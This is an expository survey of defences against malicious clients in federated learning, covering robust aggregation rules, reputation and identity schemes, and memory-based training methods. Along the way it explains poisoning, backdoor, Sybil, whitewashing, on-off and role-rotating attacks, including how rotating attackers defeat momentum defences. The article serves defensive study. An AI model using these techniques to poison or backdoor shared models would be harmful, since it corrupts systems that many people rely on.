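# Tracing malicious clients that leave and rejoin federated learning: reputation scores, smart contracts and identity

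## Federated learning, poisoned updates and clients that come back

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the results into a shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones, and Google later used it for word prediction in its Android keyboard. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also mention hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors this way.

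The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check directly whether a client trained honestly. A client may send results meant to damage or manipulate the shared model, which researchers call poisoning. If the server detects this, it can disconnect the client, but the client can reconnect, perhaps with a different attack or under a different name. Unless the server can link the two connections, it treats the returning client as new. The proposed remedies are scores that the server keeps over many rounds, reputations that programs on a blockchain record, and identity checks at admission. Their effectiveness depends on how hard it is for a client to get a new identity.

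### One round of training

Most later work starts from the algorithm that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated averaging. It runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of them goes through its own data in small batches, one or more times, and after every batch shifts the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. It then returns the parameters it has arrived at or, what amounts to the same thing, the change from the model it received. That change is the client's update. The server takes a weighted average:

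w′ = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (nₘ/n) wₘ

Here w₁ to wₘ are the models that the m clients of the round return, n₁ to nₘ are the numbers of training examples they hold, and n is the total. The average w′ is the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 10. Three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples return 11, 12 and 13. The new value is (100 × 11 + 100 × 12 + 200 × 13) / 400 = 12.25, so the client with half the data has half the weight. The server also has to trust the example counts that clients report.

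The averaging formula does not use the sender's identity. McMahan and colleagues counted this as a privacy advantage because clients could send their updates through an anonymity network such as Tor. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, adds more privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates. But hiding who sent each update also makes it harder to hold clients accountable for their past behavior.

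### What one bad update does

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts poisoning attacks by where the damage enters. In model poisoning, the client tampers with the update, for instance by reversing its sign. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed but on corrupted data, such as images with the wrong labels. A backdoor attack can use either method, and it leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it fail on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

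Averaging offers no protection against poisoned updates. Suppose three clients have equally large datasets, and their honest updates to some parameter would be 2, 3 and 4. The mean and the median are both 3. If the third client sends 40 instead of 4, the mean rises to 15 and the median stays at 3. The third client could also move the mean to −10 by sending −35, but this lowers the median only to 2, a value that an honest client sent.

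In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single malicious client that knows the other updates can make the server's weighted sum equal any vector it likes, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses. The client only has to subtract the others' contribution and add its target. "Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a machine that may send anything at all.

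Attackers can do harm without sending extreme values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, spread handwritten digits over 40 machines and flipped the labels on two of the machines (5%), so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8 and so on. Those two machines then computed their updates normally. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. With the median, it reached 87.2%. This was an early test on an easy task, but it shows the size of the effect that robust aggregation, the general name for combining rules like the median, is meant to prevent.

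### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Real updates are vectors with up to billions of entries, so the median has to be extended to vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each entry separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values of each entry, discards a fixed fraction β from each end, and averages the rest.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing such rules, includes a small worked example. In the first coordinate, three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7, and an attacker sends their average with the sign reversed, −4. The honest mean is 4, and the plain mean of all four values is 2. Trimming one value from each end leaves 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Robust aggregation limits the damage here but does not undo it, since 2.5 is still some way from 4. If the attacker had sent minus a million, the trimmed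 result would still be 2.5, whereas the plain mean would have fallen to about −250,000.

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole update vectors. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of malicious clients the server is meant to withstand. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the update with the lowest total becomes the result of the round. With five clients, f = 1 and the one-entry updates 2, 3, 4, 6 and 40, Krum uses the two nearest neighbours of each update. The totals are 5, 2, 5, 13 and 2,452, so Krum picks 3. The restriction to near neighbours matters because, if the server chose the update closest to all the others, one attacker could shift the centre by sending an extreme value, and an accomplice could send that shifted centre and be selected.

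All three rules need an honest majority. Attackers can control the median once they supply more than half of the values. The trimmed mean has to cut at least as large a share from each end as the attackers' share of the clients, so nothing is left to average if half the clients are attackers. Krum's guarantee requires n, the number of clients, to exceed 2f + 2, where f is the number of attackers. Under that condition, even attackers who send identical updates are too few to fill each other's lists of nearest neighbours, so their scores always include distances to honest updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that an adapted version of Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of picking one, needs only f below n/2.

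No aggregation rule can protect the server once half the clients are malicious. If ten clients send 3 and ten send 40, the server can't tell from the numbers which ten are honest. Protection also weakens before that point. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), measures a rule's error as its worst-case squared distance from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. With f attackers among n clients, this error is at least f/(n − 2f) for every possible rule. For 20 clients, that minimum is about 0.06 with one attacker, 0.5 with five and 4.5 with nine, and with ten the error has no upper limit. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum in its usual form is robust.

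So f needs to stay small. Expelling a malicious client lowers it, but each unnoticed return raises it again. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum don't prevent this on their own, because they treat each round separately and keep no record of which client sent which update. Expulsion also depends on judging an update to be malicious, and that judgement can be wrong. González and colleagues point out that robust rules may discard honest updates as outliers when clients hold very different data.

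### Known institutions and anonymous phones

Whether a server could keep a record of its clients depends on the application. The standard division between cross-silo and cross-device federated learning comes from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 clients, which are organisations such as hospitals or banks. The server can address each one by name, and each may take part in every round. Cross-device training uses phones or other small devices, as many as ten billion in principle. The server uses no client identifiers, and any one device will probably take part only once in a given training task. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still draws the division in nearly the same terms.

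Cross-silo projects have mostly solved the identity problem outside the software. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. All of them described collaborations under legal contracts that set penalties for violations, and every deployment had one trusted party to admit members and combine the updates. A contract does not stop a bad update, but it gives the other members a known organisation to take legal action against, and a hospital cannot easily rejoin under a new identity. One interviewee at a financial organisation saw a future role for blockchain where the members do not want a central party.

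Phones are at the other extreme. Daly and colleagues describe a run of Google's earlier system that trained a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices per round. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, an average of about 2.3 times each. A score based on two or three observations would not be very reliable, even if the server could link it to a device. Google has since moved keyboard training to a design in which phones upload encrypted data once and servers train the model inside hardware that prevents the operator from reading the data. A malicious phone can presumably still supply false data, but it no longer computes the model update.

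Clients that are removed and then reconnect are therefore a concern mainly in systems where the server can recognise a participant from one round to the next but has no contract with it and knows little about who it is.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A client can come back under the identity it had before. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes "reconnecting malicious clients", which exploit a system that does not track who is connecting and return with another attack after a filter has caught the first. To recognise a client that keeps its identity, the defender needs a record that outlasts the connection and a way to verify that identity. Keeping the record is the easier task. In *ReDS* (2012), a reputation scheme for peer-to-peer networks, each node keeps the scores of nodes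 that have left, up to a memory limit. To verify identity, Szeląg and colleagues use a cryptographic exchange, tested in simulation, in which the client must answer a challenge using the secret key belonging to its identity. They state that this assumes an attacker cannot easily change or replace its identity, which they consider most plausible in cloud environments.

If that assumption fails and the client returns under a new name, it is whitewashing, which *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) defines as re-entry under a new identity by a node that wants to reset a poor reputation. Even a complete record of past behaviour doesn't help, because the bad reputation is attached to a name that nobody uses any more. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) states that without permanent identities, a whitewasher cannot be distinguished from a legitimate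 newcomer.

The defender can have an issuer verify that a new name does not belong to an old participant. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* relies on an authentication server for this. Alternatively, the defender can give newcomers so little trust that a participant gains nothing by starting over. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) starts every newcomer at a reputation of 0 and resets negative reputations to 0, so no participant's reputation is ever lower than a newcomer's. Such a policy disadvantages honest newcomers, because the defender cannot distinguish them from whitewashers.

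In a Sybil attack, one party holds many identities at once. Li and colleagues observe that federated learning is vulnerable to this wherever participants may freely join and leave, and they cite an experiment in which two Sybils were enough to make a shared model misclassify handwritten 1s as 7s. The attack is dangerous because the honest-majority condition counts identities rather than people, so a single attacker with 101 identities controls the median against 100 honest clients. Records of past conduct help little, since all 101 identities can be new. The defender has to verify that the identities present in a round belong to different parties.

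An on-off attacker never changes its name. It behaves well until it has earned a good reputation, poisons the model for some rounds, then behaves well again to repair its score. Li and colleagues describe a version that flips labels only during the poisoning rounds. An identity check can't stop this attacker, because it is who it claims to be. The defender has to track behaviour over many rounds and decide how quickly good behaviour should make up for bad. To deter whitewashing, *ReDS* gives every newcomer the lowest score to which an optimal on-off attacker would sink, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving and rejoining.

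Papers often fail to distinguish these cases. *FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing a poisoned model, suggests finding malicious clients with Sybil detection tools, which look at internet addresses, network behaviour and social connections. Such signals may expose a hundred accounts on one computer, but they are much less useful against a lone attacker with a single genuine account. The co-utility scheme presents its starting score of zero as a deterrent to both whitewashing and Sybil attacks. The argument is sound for whitewashing, but it holds for Sybil attacks only if the score limits what an identity can do, because 101 clients with a reputation of zero still outvote 100 honest ones in an ordinary median.

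### Blockchains and smart contracts

Many of the proposals keep their scores on a blockchain, a list of records that many computers, called nodes, hold in identical copies. The records are grouped in blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link and the other nodes can see it. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that every node runs. It could, for example, hold a table of clients and scores, subtract points after a bad report and turn away anyone below a threshold, without a central party that might quietly edit the table. *A Trust and Reputation System for IoT Exploiting Distributed Ledger Technology* (2021) makes the usual security claim that nobody can alter the stored history without a 51% attack, in which one party gains control of most of the network's power to add blocks. It also concedes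 that an adversary may still change identity often if newcomers start with a high score. A blockchain alone does not establish who is behind each identity it records.

### The kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence on these remedies differ in what they can settle. Mathematical proofs establish what no scheme can achieve, or what a given scheme must achieve, under stated assumptions, but not whether a real system meets those assumptions. In simulations, researchers test a defence against attackers they designed. A good result shows that the defence stops those attackers, but its value depends heavily on whether the attackers were allowed to change names. Prototypes of reputation contracts show that the software works and what it costs to run, but not that it keeps attackers out. A controlled comparison that tests identity checks and update checks against the same Sybil attack can separate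 what each contributes. Protocol designs come with arguments about what a server can still trace when clients' updates or names are hidden from it. Only live training runs on public blockchains involve strangers who can make real money by cheating, but nobody controls the conditions, and outsiders can rarely be sure which identities belong to the same person.

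## Theory of cheap identities: why newcomers cannot be fully trusted

The main theoretical results on cheap identities predate federated learning. They come from the study of file-sharing networks, online auctions and discussion forums, where anyone can open a new account in a minute. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, treat whitewashing and Sybil attacks as separate threats, and the theory of each developed separately. Researchers studying Sybil attacks examine whether a system can determine how many parties it is dealing with, while those studying whitewashing examine how it should treat a stranger who may be an old offender.

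### One party, many identities

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer can tell whether two others, known to it only through their messages, are different machines. It can rely on a trusted authority, on its own tests, or on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority, the other two methods fail in any large network.

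A test can show that two identities belong to different parties only if it sets a task that one party could not do alone. The tester might send every identity a puzzle that takes a minute of computing and accept those that answer within the minute. But the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the weakest client is an old phone and the attacker rents machines with 101 times its computing power, the attacker can pass as 101 clients and outvote 100 honest ones. Such tests force the attacker to spend computing power on each fake identity, but that isn't enough to prevent the attack when devices differ this much.

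The tester also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can make each identity store a large block of random data and keep asking for excerpts. An attacker that reuses the same space for several identities will eventually fail to return one. However, the test is only effective if the block fills most of a participant's storage, which leaves little room for useful work.

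An expelled client no longer has to support its old identity, so it can use the same resources to rejoin under a new one. Even if continuous testing limited each machine to one identity at a time, a single machine could still go through a hundred identities in succession.

Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers makes things worse. If a newcomer needs q participants to vouch for it, attackers who hold q accepted identities can admit as many more as they like. Even a weak attacker can gain extra identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. If there are 100 honest participants and five must vouch for a newcomer, the attacker can pass the tests of five under one name, those of the next five under another, and so on, until it has 20 identities.

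Douceur concluded that large systems need an identity authority, though it may be implicit, as when a system relies on internet addresses, which a central body allocates, or on keys built into hardware. Such systems depend on arrangements they do not control. Douceur gives the example of a change to internet addressing that undermined a storage network's identity scheme. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that about half of the 90 papers it covers either recommended certification or offered no solution. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces the weakness of peer-to-peer networks to the lack of admission control and of a trusted authority.

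Federated learning has a central server, but the server can combine updates without identifying its clients. Unless the server or an issuer it trusts ties names to people, devices or organisations, the server is in the same position as Douceur's tester.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Now suppose that each party uses one identity at a time but can replace it for free. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled this as a repeated game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each period, the players meet in random pairs, and each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, while the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so the average player stays for 1/α periods. Everyone can look up what an identity has done, but they can't tell a player with a new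 identity from a newcomer.

With fixed names, a mild rule keeps players honest: they cooperate with newcomers and anyone in good standing, and defect for one period against a player who has just broken the rule. A cheater then gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next period, which deters any player who is likely to stay. The shared record makes this cooperation much easier to sustain. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, compares the game with one in which players remember only their own past partners. With the record, cooperation can last if players value the next period at least half as much as the present one. Without the record, players in a population of 100 would have to value the next period about 99.5% as much as the present one, because they rarely meet the same partner again.

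The mild rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat for the extra point, change identity and meet cooperative partners again in the next period. Friedman and Resnick also considered a much harsher rule, under which everyone defects for ever once anybody has cheated. In theory this sustains full cooperation, since a cheat gains nothing from a new name if everyone is defecting. But a single typing mistake or malicious player would also make everyone defect for ever, and in a large population one or the other occurs almost every period.

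The rule that survives mistakes makes newcomers pay dues. When an established player in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects. This happens only in a randomly chosen share of periods, just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Take α = 0.1, with many players and very few mistakes. A cheat gains 1 point and is still in the game next period with probability 0.9. If dues apply in that period, being a newcomer costs it 1.9 points on average: 2 if it meets an established player, and 1 if it meets another newcomer, whom it could otherwise have exploited. The share s therefore has to satisfy

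0.9 × 1.9 × s = 1

which gives s ≈ 0.58.

Dues make the players as a group worse off, because the newcomer loses 2 points and the established player gains only 1. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when players stay for ten periods on average and 0.89 when they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick proved, for α below 0.3, that no other equilibrium gives a noticeably higher average payoff if the population is large and mistakes are rare but always possible. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that starting over is unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer points from newcomers to established players, even though this penalizes honest newcomers for something they have not done.

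Some online traders are more cautious with newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When people traded game cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee is a more explicit form of dues. It wastes nothing if it only transfers money, but it works badly when some participants are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With α = 0.1, a fee that deters the wealthy from cheating has to exceed 100 points. A poor player can earn at most about 10 points during an average stay, so would not join. A deposit that cheaters forfeit, the idea behind stakes in blockchain schemes, requires some authority to decide who has cheated.

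Friedman and Resnick preferred anonymous identifiers limited to one per person within a given "arena", such as a group of related forums. To illustrate the procedure, they described a player who writes a new pseudonym on a letter, puts it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has not had a pseudonym for this arena before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The player then takes out the letter and uses it as a certificate. The intermediary knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one. The digital version uses blind signatures, an early relative of the anonymous credentials in some federated learning protocols.

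Players can then safely trust newcomers who show such a certificate and distrust everyone else. In the model this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes. It also requires Douceur's authority again, because the intermediary has to know who the applicants really are. Someone who can use other people's real identities can still collect several certificates. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists "pseudonym parties", where people prove in person that they exist, as a more recent way to enforce one identity per person.

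### When a new name pays

Dues, fees and low newcomer scores all rest on the same comparison. Suppose that a client gains G from misconduct and that the server always catches and expels it. A new identity costs C, and its owner then spends k rounds on probation, earning b less per round than an established client. Misconduct followed by a change of name pays if

G > C + k × b

Suppose a scheme charges 20 tokens for registration and pays established clients 10 tokens a round, but pays newcomers only 4 tokens for each of their first five rounds. Returning under a new name then costs 20 + 5 × 6 = 50 tokens. A client that accepts 60 tokens from a rival to damage the model and then rejoins gains 10 tokens, while one that accepts 40 loses 10. Extending probation to seven rounds raises the cost of returning to 62 tokens and makes the 60-token offer unprofitable, but every honest newcomer bears the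 same higher cost.

Imperfect detection weakens the deterrent. If the server catches only half of misconduct, the expected cost under the five-round rule is 25 tokens, and the offer of 40 tokens becomes worth taking. To restore the original deterrent, the scheme would have to double the cost of starting again, which honest newcomers would also pay.

### Reputations built on fake praise

Dues deter cheats only if a good reputation is hard to get. Where participants rate one another, a party with many identities can have them rate each other highly. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which scoring methods withstand this. They treated the ratings as a graph, with an arrow from each rater to each participant it rates. A reputation function is any method that turns this graph into scores. It is symmetric if participants' scores depend only on their positions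 in the graph, not on their names. One symmetric function is PageRank, which Google's founders developed to score a web page by the links to it and the scores of the pages they come from.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can stop an attacker from using fake identities to catch up with participants ranked above it, unless the function gives everyone the same score. Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. The attacker creates a fake copy of every other participant and reproduces all the ratings among the copies. The graph then has two identical halves that meet at the attacker. Each copy has the same position as its original, so it must get the same score, and the attacker owns an identity that ties with the highest-ranked honest participant. In practice the attack can be much smaller. In Tang's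 example with three web pages, the owner of one page raises its PageRank score from 0.21 to 0.41, overtaking the other two, by adding a single fake page and removing the original page's link to the rest.

Asymmetric functions can do better because they measure trust from a fixed starting point that the attacker does not control. The maximum-flow method treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. A participant's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the participant evaluating it. If a server trusts client B with 3 units and B trusts client M with 2, M's score is 2. M can create 1,000 fake clients and rate them highly, but any trust that reaches them from the server must pass through the pipe from B to M, so neither M nor any of its fakes can score more than 2.

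M can still improve its rank by lowering the scores of others. If part of a competitor's score flows through M, M can withdraw its own rating of that competitor. Tang shows that scoring by the shortest chain of ratings prevents this too, but this method ignores most of the information in the graph, so a participant with one direct rating ranks above one with hundreds of indirect ratings.

For federated learning, the more serious problem is that the scores of fake identities add up. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can gain without limit under maximum flow even though no fake outscores its owner. M's 1,000 fakes have 2 units each, or 2,000 together. If a server used such scores as weights in its average, M would far outweigh the honest clients. To prevent this, the server would have to cap the combined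 weight of everyone whose trust comes through M. *MeritRank* (2022) also lists maximum flow among the methods that earlier work reported as Sybil tolerant but that turn out to be vulnerable.

*Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for online marketplaces of AI agents, still uses this approach. It limits a seller's score to the total that the buyer has already settled with sellers it knows. Fake accounts cannot raise that limit, but all sellers who reach the limit tie, so the buyer cannot rank them.

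### Which assumptions hold in federated learning

Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies directly only where clients rate one another. In many systems the server scores the updates itself, so there are no ratings to forge. But if it scores each update by how well it agrees with the others, fake clients can still raise each other's scores by sending matching updates, much as they could by rating each other highly. A server that checks updates against its own test data has something closer to the fixed starting point of the asymmetric methods.

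Friedman and Resnick's model assumes that everyone can see exactly what each identity did, but a federated learning server can only infer misconduct from an update. Players who make mistakes in the model are a fair stand-in for honest clients that the server misjudges, as both have to go through probation again.

Probation must also make the client give up something it values. In ordinary federated averaging, every client that the server picks receives the current model, whether it is new or not. Giving a newcomer's updates less weight therefore takes nothing from an attacker that only wants the model, though it does reduce what the model learns from honest newcomers' data. Probation becomes a real penalty only if the server pays for contributions or reserves better models for established clients.

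Deterring cheating also requires participants who expect to stay. If players in Friedman and Resnick's game stayed for only 2.3 periods, the average for phones in the Japanese keyboard run that Daly and colleagues describe, established players would have to exploit newcomers in 113% of periods to deter cheating, which is impossible. A keyboard project has different payoffs, but in either setting a client that won't return has no future benefits to lose.

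The attacker's motive is the largest difference. Friedman and Resnick allowed for a few malicious players who enjoy harming others, but treated them like random mistakes. Dues keep the other players cooperating but don't deter the malicious ones. Someone who wants to ruin a model may value the damage enough to accept any fee or probation that honest newcomers would.

Probation can still slow such an attacker down. Suppose newcomers' updates carry no weight for five rounds, and the server expels the attacker right after its first poisoned update that counts. An attacker using one identity at a time can then do damage only every sixth round, but with six identities that start one round apart, one finishes probation each round and the attacker can poison every round. So even to slow an attacker down, probation needs some limit on how many identities one party can hold at once.

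Limiting each person to one identifier works regardless of the attacker's motive, because it prevents an expelled attacker from returning under a new name instead of making the return unprofitable. It also makes wrong decisions harder to undo, because an honest client that the server expels by mistake can't return under a new name either. Friedman and Resnick's rule for fixed names avoids this problem by punishing a player for only one period, but such a short ban would do little to deter an attacker who wants to do harm.

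## Theory of robust training: what memory of past updates adds and when it fails

In the theory of easily replaced identities, a record of past conduct lets others punish a cheat. In training theory, such a record can also expose an attack that a single round does not reveal. Honest updates vary from round to round because each client computes them from a small random batch of its data. An attacker can hide a harmful bias inside that variation, but a series of updates from the same client can reveal it.

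### Small biases that add up

Suppose the honest updates to some parameter average 1, with a standard deviation of 3, and one client in five is malicious and always sends −1. In any one round, −1 looks ordinary because it is less than one standard deviation below the honest average. Yet in a large group of clients, the malicious updates pull the median down from 1 to about 0.04, so the parameter hardly moves. The malicious clients can do this in every round without sending an outlier.

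Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no one-round rule can solve this problem. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the senders' names are shuffled in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. If a fraction δ of the clients is malicious and honest updates have variance σ², then on some training problems the error of such a method stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ, however long it runs. The attack does more harm when μ is smaller, meaning that the error rises less sharply around the best model. The minimum number of malicious clients required by the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

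If a fifth of the updates are low in every round, a server that doesn't know who sent them can't tell why. The same malicious fifth of clients may be sending them, in which case the server should ignore them. Or all clients may be honest, each getting a low result about one time in five, in which case the server should count them. The server could tell which is true by tracking the senders over several rounds.

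Remembering only the combined result is not enough. Karimireddy and colleagues also introduced centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's combined update and limits how far each client can move it. It doesn't record which client sent which update, so the theorem still applies, and its accuracy dropped when they tested it against such an attack.

### Averaging each client's updates over time

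Their remedy is worker momentum ("worker" is another word for client). Instead of its latest gradient, the change that its current batch of data suggests, each client sends a running average:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − α) mᵢ(t − 1) + α gᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is client i's gradient in round t, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old gradients fade. The average reaches back about 1/α rounds, or 100 rounds if α is 0.01. Averaging over that many rounds cancels most random noise but leaves a constant bias unchanged. In the example above, a plain average over 100 rounds shrinks the honest standard deviation from 3 to 0.3. The malicious average stays at −1, which is now more than six standard deviations from the honest average, and the median of all the averages is about 0.90 instead of 0.04. This works if the model changes slowly enough for old gradients to remain relevant.

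Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum, together with a suitable robust aggregation rule, removes the error floor. The average squared gradient, a standard measure of how far training is from settling, falls roughly as

√[(σ²/T) × (1/n + δ)]

where T is the number of rounds and n the number of clients. Attackers still slow training down. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the formula implies about 11 times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

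The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that when clients' data differ, momentum reduces the part of the error that comes from random noise, but some error caused by the differences remains. Their matching lower bounds show that a sharper analysis could not remove it. The choice of α also matters in practice. In simulations with an image classifier in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), one training method's accuracy under one attack ranged from about 20% to 46% depending on α.

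The guarantee also requires the same clients to remain malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the set of malicious clients can change every round, the error floor applies to all algorithms, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, to stop clients from impersonating others or taking part under several names. Much of the later theory still assumes a fixed set. For example, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) divides the clients once into honest and malicious groups.

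### When the malicious role moves

The set of malicious clients can change if an attacker loses control of one hijacked machine and hijacks another. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows how this defeats momentum. A client that becomes honest again keeps averaging its clean gradients with the earlier poisoned ones and needs a "healing phase" of about 1/α rounds, so the attacker only has to return before that phase ends.

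The attack uses three clients. One is malicious at any time, and the role passes to the next client every 1/(3α) rounds. If α is 1/90, each client is malicious for 30 rounds and then honest for 60. After those 60 rounds, its average of past updates still contains (1 − 1/90)⁶⁰, or about 51%, of the bias. From the second cycle on, all three averages therefore contain at least half of the bias in every round. No aggregation rule can select a clean average, because none exists, even though two of the three clients are currently honest. The attacker can make the bias arbitrarily large. With α near 1/√T, the value recommended in the theory, the attack needs only about √T changes of role.

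A long memory thus protects against a fixed set of attackers but makes clients slower to recover when the set changes. Dorfman and colleagues simulated this with 17 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits, eight of them malicious. When a new random group of eight took over every 100 rounds, momentum with α = 0.01 failed. With α = 0.1, it worked well even when the group changed every 20 rounds.

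### DynaBRO averages within a round

DynaBRO, the method that Dorfman and colleagues propose instead, reduces noise inside each round, so it needs no averages from earlier rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients for the current model, each from fresh data.
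3. For each client, the server takes the first gradient alone, the average of the first half and the average of all of them. It then applies a robust aggregation rule across the clients to each of these, which gives three results: a₁, a_half and a_all.
4. The server updates the model with a₁ + 2ᴶ × (a_all − a_half).
5. If a_all and a_half lie further apart than honest noise would explain, or if 2ᴶ exceeds T, the server drops the correction and uses a₁ alone.

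The correction for a given J is multiplied by 2ᴶ but occurs with probability 1/2ᴶ, so the two factors cancel on average, and the differences for successive values of J add up. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the expected update equals the one the server would get from 512 gradients per client, although each client computes fewer than 15 on average. The check in the last step is necessary because a client that turns malicious halfway through a round could corrupt a_all, and the factor 2ᴶ would magnify the damage.

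Dorfman and colleagues proved that DynaBRO nearly matches the best known convergence rate for a fixed set of malicious clients if roles change in no more than about √T of the T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit is 100 rounds in a run of 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 in a run of a million (0.1%). Above the limit, the error grows in proportion to the share of rounds in which roles change.

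Only role changes made while clients are computing count towards this limit. The attacker may change roles between rounds any number of times, because DynaBRO carries no client's history forward. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Karimireddy and colleagues, in which each client computes a single gradient per round. In DynaBRO, each client computes several gradients per round, and the attacker has to keep the roles fixed during that time.

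The theorem assumes that the number of clients is fixed, fewer than half are malicious in any round, all clients draw from the same data, and the noise has a hard limit. In the digit simulations, DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable however often the malicious group changed, but Dorfman and colleagues ran these tests without the check in step 5. On a harder image task with few malicious clients, momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO.

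### What changes when the attacker takes a new name

Momentum fails when the malicious role moves between clients, because a client that has just stopped being malicious still has malicious updates in its history. An attacker that leaves and rejoins under a new name is a different case, because it starts with an empty history.

With worker momentum, each honest client keeps its own average, and the server combines only the vectors received in that round. A malicious client can send any vector it wants under an old name or a new one, so renaming gives it no extra influence as long as it holds one identity at a time and does not corrupt any honest client's average. Changing names between rounds does not affect DynaBRO either. But both theorems only limit the harm from attackers that are present, and neither covers a party that returns under enough names to take the majority, as in a Sybil attack.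 The momentum proof also assumes that all clients start together, so it does not cover honest newcomers, whose short averages are noisier.

A new name matters more when the server judges clients by their records. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) deals with this through probation. A newcomer's gradients are left out of the average until randomly chosen participants have checked and approved a set number in a row. That number should be large enough for the model to recover from an earlier attack before a banned participant can earn trust again. Like Douceur's puzzles, probation makes an attacker spend computing power on each identity. However, participants check a gradient by repeating the calculation on a publicly known batch of data, and a federated learning server can't repeat a calculation on data that never leaves the client.

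### Rounds with a malicious majority

The guarantees so far assume that every client takes part in every round. Federated averaging uses a random sample, which can contain a malicious majority even when most clients are honest. Suppose that 5 of 20 clients are malicious and the server draws 4 per round. There are 4,845 possible samples. Three malicious clients and one honest one make up 10 × 15 = 150 of them, and four malicious clients make up 5. The probability of a malicious majority is therefore

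155 / 4,845 ≈ 3.2%

per round, and the probability of at least one such round in 100 is 1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Another 21.7% of rounds are ties, in which the honest clients have no majority either.

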